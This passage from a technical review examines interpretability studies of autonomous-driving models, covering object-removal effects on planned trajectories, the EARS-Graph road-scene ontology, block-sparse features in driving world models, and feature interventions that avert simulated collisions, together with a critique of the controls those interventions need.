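The choice of layer is another likely reason. The SAE's input was a vector that combines the image with the car's past motion and intended route. The image alone accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation in the features, compared with 26.1 per cent for the route and 24.0 per cent for past motion; combinations of the three accounted for the rest. The main groups of features corresponded to left turns, right turns, slow driving and fast driving. This late in a model, a feature may well represent "slow down" and no longer the thing that makes slowing down necessary.

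In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) edited only the image. They removed 3,062 objects from 210 street scenes, one at a time, and filled each gap with plausible background. They then measured how far, on average, each removal moved the trajectory planned by Alpamayo 1. Alpamayo 1 is a vision-language-action model, which combines a vision transformer and a language model with a network that plans trajectories.

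| Removed object | Number | Average shift (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.40 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 |

Larger objects caused larger shifts, so the gap between buses and cars may be due to their size rather than to the model treating them as different kinds of road user. It is also unclear why a fire hydrant would matter more than a person. With only 17 hydrants, this result could be chance, or the model may have reacted to traces of the editing. Filling in patches of empty road the same size as the objects would show how much of the shift the editing causes.

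The results for single objects were also unstable. Panda and colleagues ran the planner, which has a random component, three times. Only about 40 per cent of the objects ranked among the three most influential in a scene stayed in the top three across the runs.

Removing an object had a similar effect on the vision transformer's activations whatever the object's class. The classes differed only from about layer 15 of the language model, where removing buses had the largest effect, removing trucks had a smaller one, and removing cars or bicycles had almost none. This order again follows size, so it is weak evidence on whether the model has separate categories for them.

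### A fixed vocabulary for road scenes

To compare features with an ontology, researchers need to know which objects are in each scene and how they relate. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) created the EARS-Graph dataset for this purpose in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*. It describes each image as a network of objects and relations drawn from a fixed vocabulary.

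The objects include lanes, lane boundaries, traffic lights and vehicles, with car, truck and bus as kinds of vehicle. Objects can have states, such as red or stationary. Eleven types of relation connect objects, such as "vehicle in lane" and "ahead of". Some facts follow from others. For example, if a truck is ahead of a bus and the bus is ahead of a car, the truck is ahead of the car. The dataset also separates false from unknown, so an unrecorded relation isn't assumed to be false.

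The EARS-Graph covers 300 images from 50 drives in Singapore, Boston, Las Vegas and Pittsburgh. Programs generated the scoring labels from maps and existing detectors, and Tao and colleagues have no estimate of how accurate those labels are across the dataset. The dataset has no labels for pedestrians, so it can't be used to test the category that matters most for safety.

Tao and colleagues used it to examine three driving world models, DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM. A driving world model predicts how a traffic scene will develop and plans the car's own actions. The researchers took activations from three layers of each model, nine layers in all.

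They compared ordinary SAE features with block features. An SAE feature is one direction with a single activation, so it can only become stronger or weaker. A block is a small subspace, here with four directions that switch on and off together. Its four values can also encode which variant of something is present. For example, one block could respond to all cars and encode their orientation.

Suppose a block with only two directions has the activations (3, 4) at one position and (−3, 4) at another. Its strength, the length of its contribution, is 5 at both positions. But its reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 5 at the first position and 1.4 at the second. Tao and colleagues scored both the strength and the readings along directions. In their own version, a block can also contribute to neighbouring positions, because roads and other large structures extend over many positions.

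*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (Swann, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found blocks for a robot's gripper position and for fruit and vegetables. Changing these blocks altered the robot's predicted actions in predictable ways.

### Eleven tests of the features

Four of the eleven tests measure whether a single feature or block marks the right part of the image. Tao and colleagues chose the best feature or block for each kind of object using 232 images, then tested it on 66 others. For the remaining tests, they averaged the reconstructed activations over each object's region and trained linear models to predict a relation or state. These probes use the whole reconstruction, so they don't show that any single feature represents "ahead of" or "red".

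The table gives the results for Tao and colleagues' block features, averaged over the nine layers. They trained these blocks on the smaller of two training sets and read them by strength. The F1 scores measure how well areas or predictions match the labels. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

| Test | Measure | Score | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate roads | F1 | 0.65 | 65 images |
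| Locate cars | F1 | 0.32 | 57 images |
| Locate trucks and buses | F1 | 0.23 | 36 images |
| Locate traffic lights | F1 | 0.05 | 10 images |
| Is one vehicle ahead of another? | balanced accuracy | 0.84 | 130 pairs |
| Is one vehicle to the left of another? | balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 120 pairs |
| Is a vehicle in a given lane? | balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 582 pairs |
| Are two vehicles in the same lane? | balanced accuracy | 0.78 | 54 pairs |
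| Is one ahead of the other in the same lane? | F1 | 0.36 | 46 pairs |
| Is a traffic light red or green? | balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 17 lights |
| Is a car stationary or moving? | balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 202 cars |

The main comparison covered seven types of SAE and block features and two training sets. The mean F1 for locating objects ranged from 0.17 to 0.35, and the mean score for the five tests of relations ranged from 0.70 to 0.74.

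Most single features and blocks therefore match objects rather loosely. An F1 of 0.32 for cars corresponds to an IoU of about 0.19, similar to that of the better neurons in Network Dissection. The score for roads corresponds to an IoU of about 0.48, but roads fill much of the image and lie in roughly the same place each time. The test also leaves out images without the object in question, so a car feature's score does not drop if the feature also activates on empty roads.

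The result for traffic lights looks very poor, but this may be largely due to the layer's coarse grid. DriveWAM, for instance, divides the image into only 8 by 14 cells. If a light fills 5 per cent of a cell, a feature that marks exactly that cell has perfect recall but a precision of 0.05, which gives an F1 below 0.1.

The good scores for relations may be misleading for a different reason. Tao and colleagues gave the probes the activations from each vehicle's region. Activations in a vision network often indicate their position in the image, so a probe could tell which vehicle is further left even if the network doesn't represent the relation "left of". Some tests also had very few examples. Only five pairs had one vehicle ahead of the other in the same lane, and only five of the traffic lights were red.

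Blocks usually located cars better than SAE features. In the middle layer of DriveWAM, for example, the average F1 was 0.40 for blocks and 0.29 for SAE features, with dictionaries trained on the larger dataset. However, each method could use 64 features or blocks at a time, and a block has four numbers, so most of the block methods could use four times as many numbers.

Tao and colleagues state that these scores measure agreement with the labels, and that only interventions can show whether the model's behaviour depends on a feature.

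### Two avoided collisions

For the interventions, Tao and colleagues looked for scenes where a model's planned trajectory would cause a collision in NAVSIM. The simulated car follows its plan for four seconds without updating it, and the other vehicles move as they did in the recording. Two examples from SimWAM show different kinds of edit.

In the first scene, the car ran into a box truck. Block 460 in layer 15 was the best block for locating cars and responded to their rear ends. Tao and colleagues added a direction within this block to the activations in the region of the truck. The car then approached more slowly, reached the same point on its route about half a second later and avoided the truck.

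In the second scene, the car hits a delivery van. Block 952 in layer 7 was the third-best block for locating roads. When the researchers removed its contribution everywhere in the image, the car slowed down, changed its path by up to 0.31 metres and passed the van safely. Both edits worked in three runs with different random noise, and the new trajectories also met the benchmark's requirements for comfort, direction and staying on the road.

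The first edit is less informative about cars than it seems, because Tao and colleagues chose the added direction to slow the vehicle down. They used another scene to look for a direction within the block that would reduce speed with little sideways movement, without reducing the block's response to cars. Three random directions in the same block did not prevent the collision, so the choice of direction matters. But the selected direction also worked when they added it outside the region of the truck, which would be unexpected if it worked by strengthening the model's detection of that truck.

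The edits were also very large. Tao and colleagues measured the size of an edit relative to the activations before it:

relative size = ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖

The result was 10.34 for the first edit and 2.54 for the second. Removing a block's contribution can change an activation by more than its original size because contributions from different blocks partly cancel. If two blocks contribute 5 and −4, the activation is 1, and removing the first leaves −4, a change five times the original activation. After changes this large, the later layers receive activations very unlike those in normal driving, so their response may be weak evidence of how the model ordinarily uses the block.

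The controls for the second edit gave mixed results. When the researchers rotated the block's contribution at random instead of removing it, one of three rotations also prevented the collision. Removing the contribution only near the van, or only elsewhere, did not prevent it. The model therefore seems to depend on the block's contribution across the whole scene, but a random disturbance can sometimes prevent the collision too.

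Both examples come from an extensive search. Tao and colleagues screened more than 75,000 scenes per model and selected 16 collision cases, eight from SimWAM and eight from a version of DriveLaW. For each case, they tried different blocks, strengths, directions, image regions and combinations. The best edits prevented the collision in 15 of the 16 cases on the run used to choose them. They prevented it in all three runs in 11 cases, and in 6 of those the new trajectory also met every driving requirement in every run.

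Some successes are likely with so many attempts, especially since a small delay or a slightly different path can avoid many collisions. The additional runs used the same scenes and changed only the random noise, so they can't show whether an edit would help in other scenes.

Tao and colleagues also measured the two blocks' unedited activity in 122 other scenes and compared it with the share of the car's lane that was free of vehicles. Block 460 was more active when less of the lane was free (correlation −0.69), and block 952 was more active when more of it was free (0.64). The correlations shrank to −0.30 and 0.45 after they allowed for differences between drives and for the areas of lanes, roads and vehicles in the image. Both blocks thus carry some information about whether the way ahead is clear, a concept related to cars and roads but distinct from both.

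### Linking an effect to a named concept

Suppose amplifying a feature called "pedestrian" makes a car brake. The feature might represent pedestrians, but it might also represent crossings, where pedestrians often appear, or a general command to slow down. Or the model might brake in response to any large enough change to its activations. Different controls can rule out these alternatives.

To test whether an edit just disturbs the model in general, a researcher can apply edits of the same size to random features that are active about as often. If many of them also make the car brake, the effect isn't specific to the "pedestrian" feature. If the researcher found the original edit by searching, they need to search the random features equally thoroughly. For block 460, they would look for the direction that slows the car most in blocks that have nothing to do with cars. The random directions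 that Tao and colleagues tried don't provide this comparison, because they lay within the same block and weren't selected for their effect.

To check whether an edit worked only by luck, a researcher can set its feature, direction and strength in advance and then test it on other drives, including ones where the car already drove well. An edit that prevents one collision by slowing the car might make it stop for no reason elsewhere. Motzkus and Bernhard's test was stronger in this respect than the two collision cases because they applied the same edit to the whole evaluation set, which revealed the drop in progress.

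The effect should also be limited to the behaviour one would expect. Gagvani and colleagues measured this as selectivity:

selectivity = size of the effect on one property / sum of the sizes of the effects on all properties

The properties were braking, acceleration, sideways movement, curvature, the gap between the scores of the two best candidate trajectories, and how widely the candidates spread. The researchers divided each effect by the property's normal variation to make the effects comparable. The best feature for braking had a selectivity of 0.715, meaning that about 72% of its total effect was on braking. It increased braking in every tested scene. But selectivity depends only on what the car does, not why, so a feature for braking in general would score as well as a feature for pedestrians.

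Using matched images can separate these two possibilities and also avoids oversized edits. Suppose the feature has an activation of 6 in a scene with a pedestrian on the road and 0.5 in the same scene without one. Setting it to 0.5 in the first image should reduce the braking, and setting it to 6 in the second should cause some braking. Both values occur in ordinary driving, so neither edit gives the later layers an unusual value for this feature. In a scene with a red light and no pedestrian, setting the feature to 0.5 should not change the braking.

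The same method can test whether the feature is at the right level of an ontology. If a cyclist replaces the pedestrian, a feature for pedestrians should become inactive, and the car should brake because of other features. A feature for road users should stay active, and reducing it should weaken braking for both pedestrians and cyclists.
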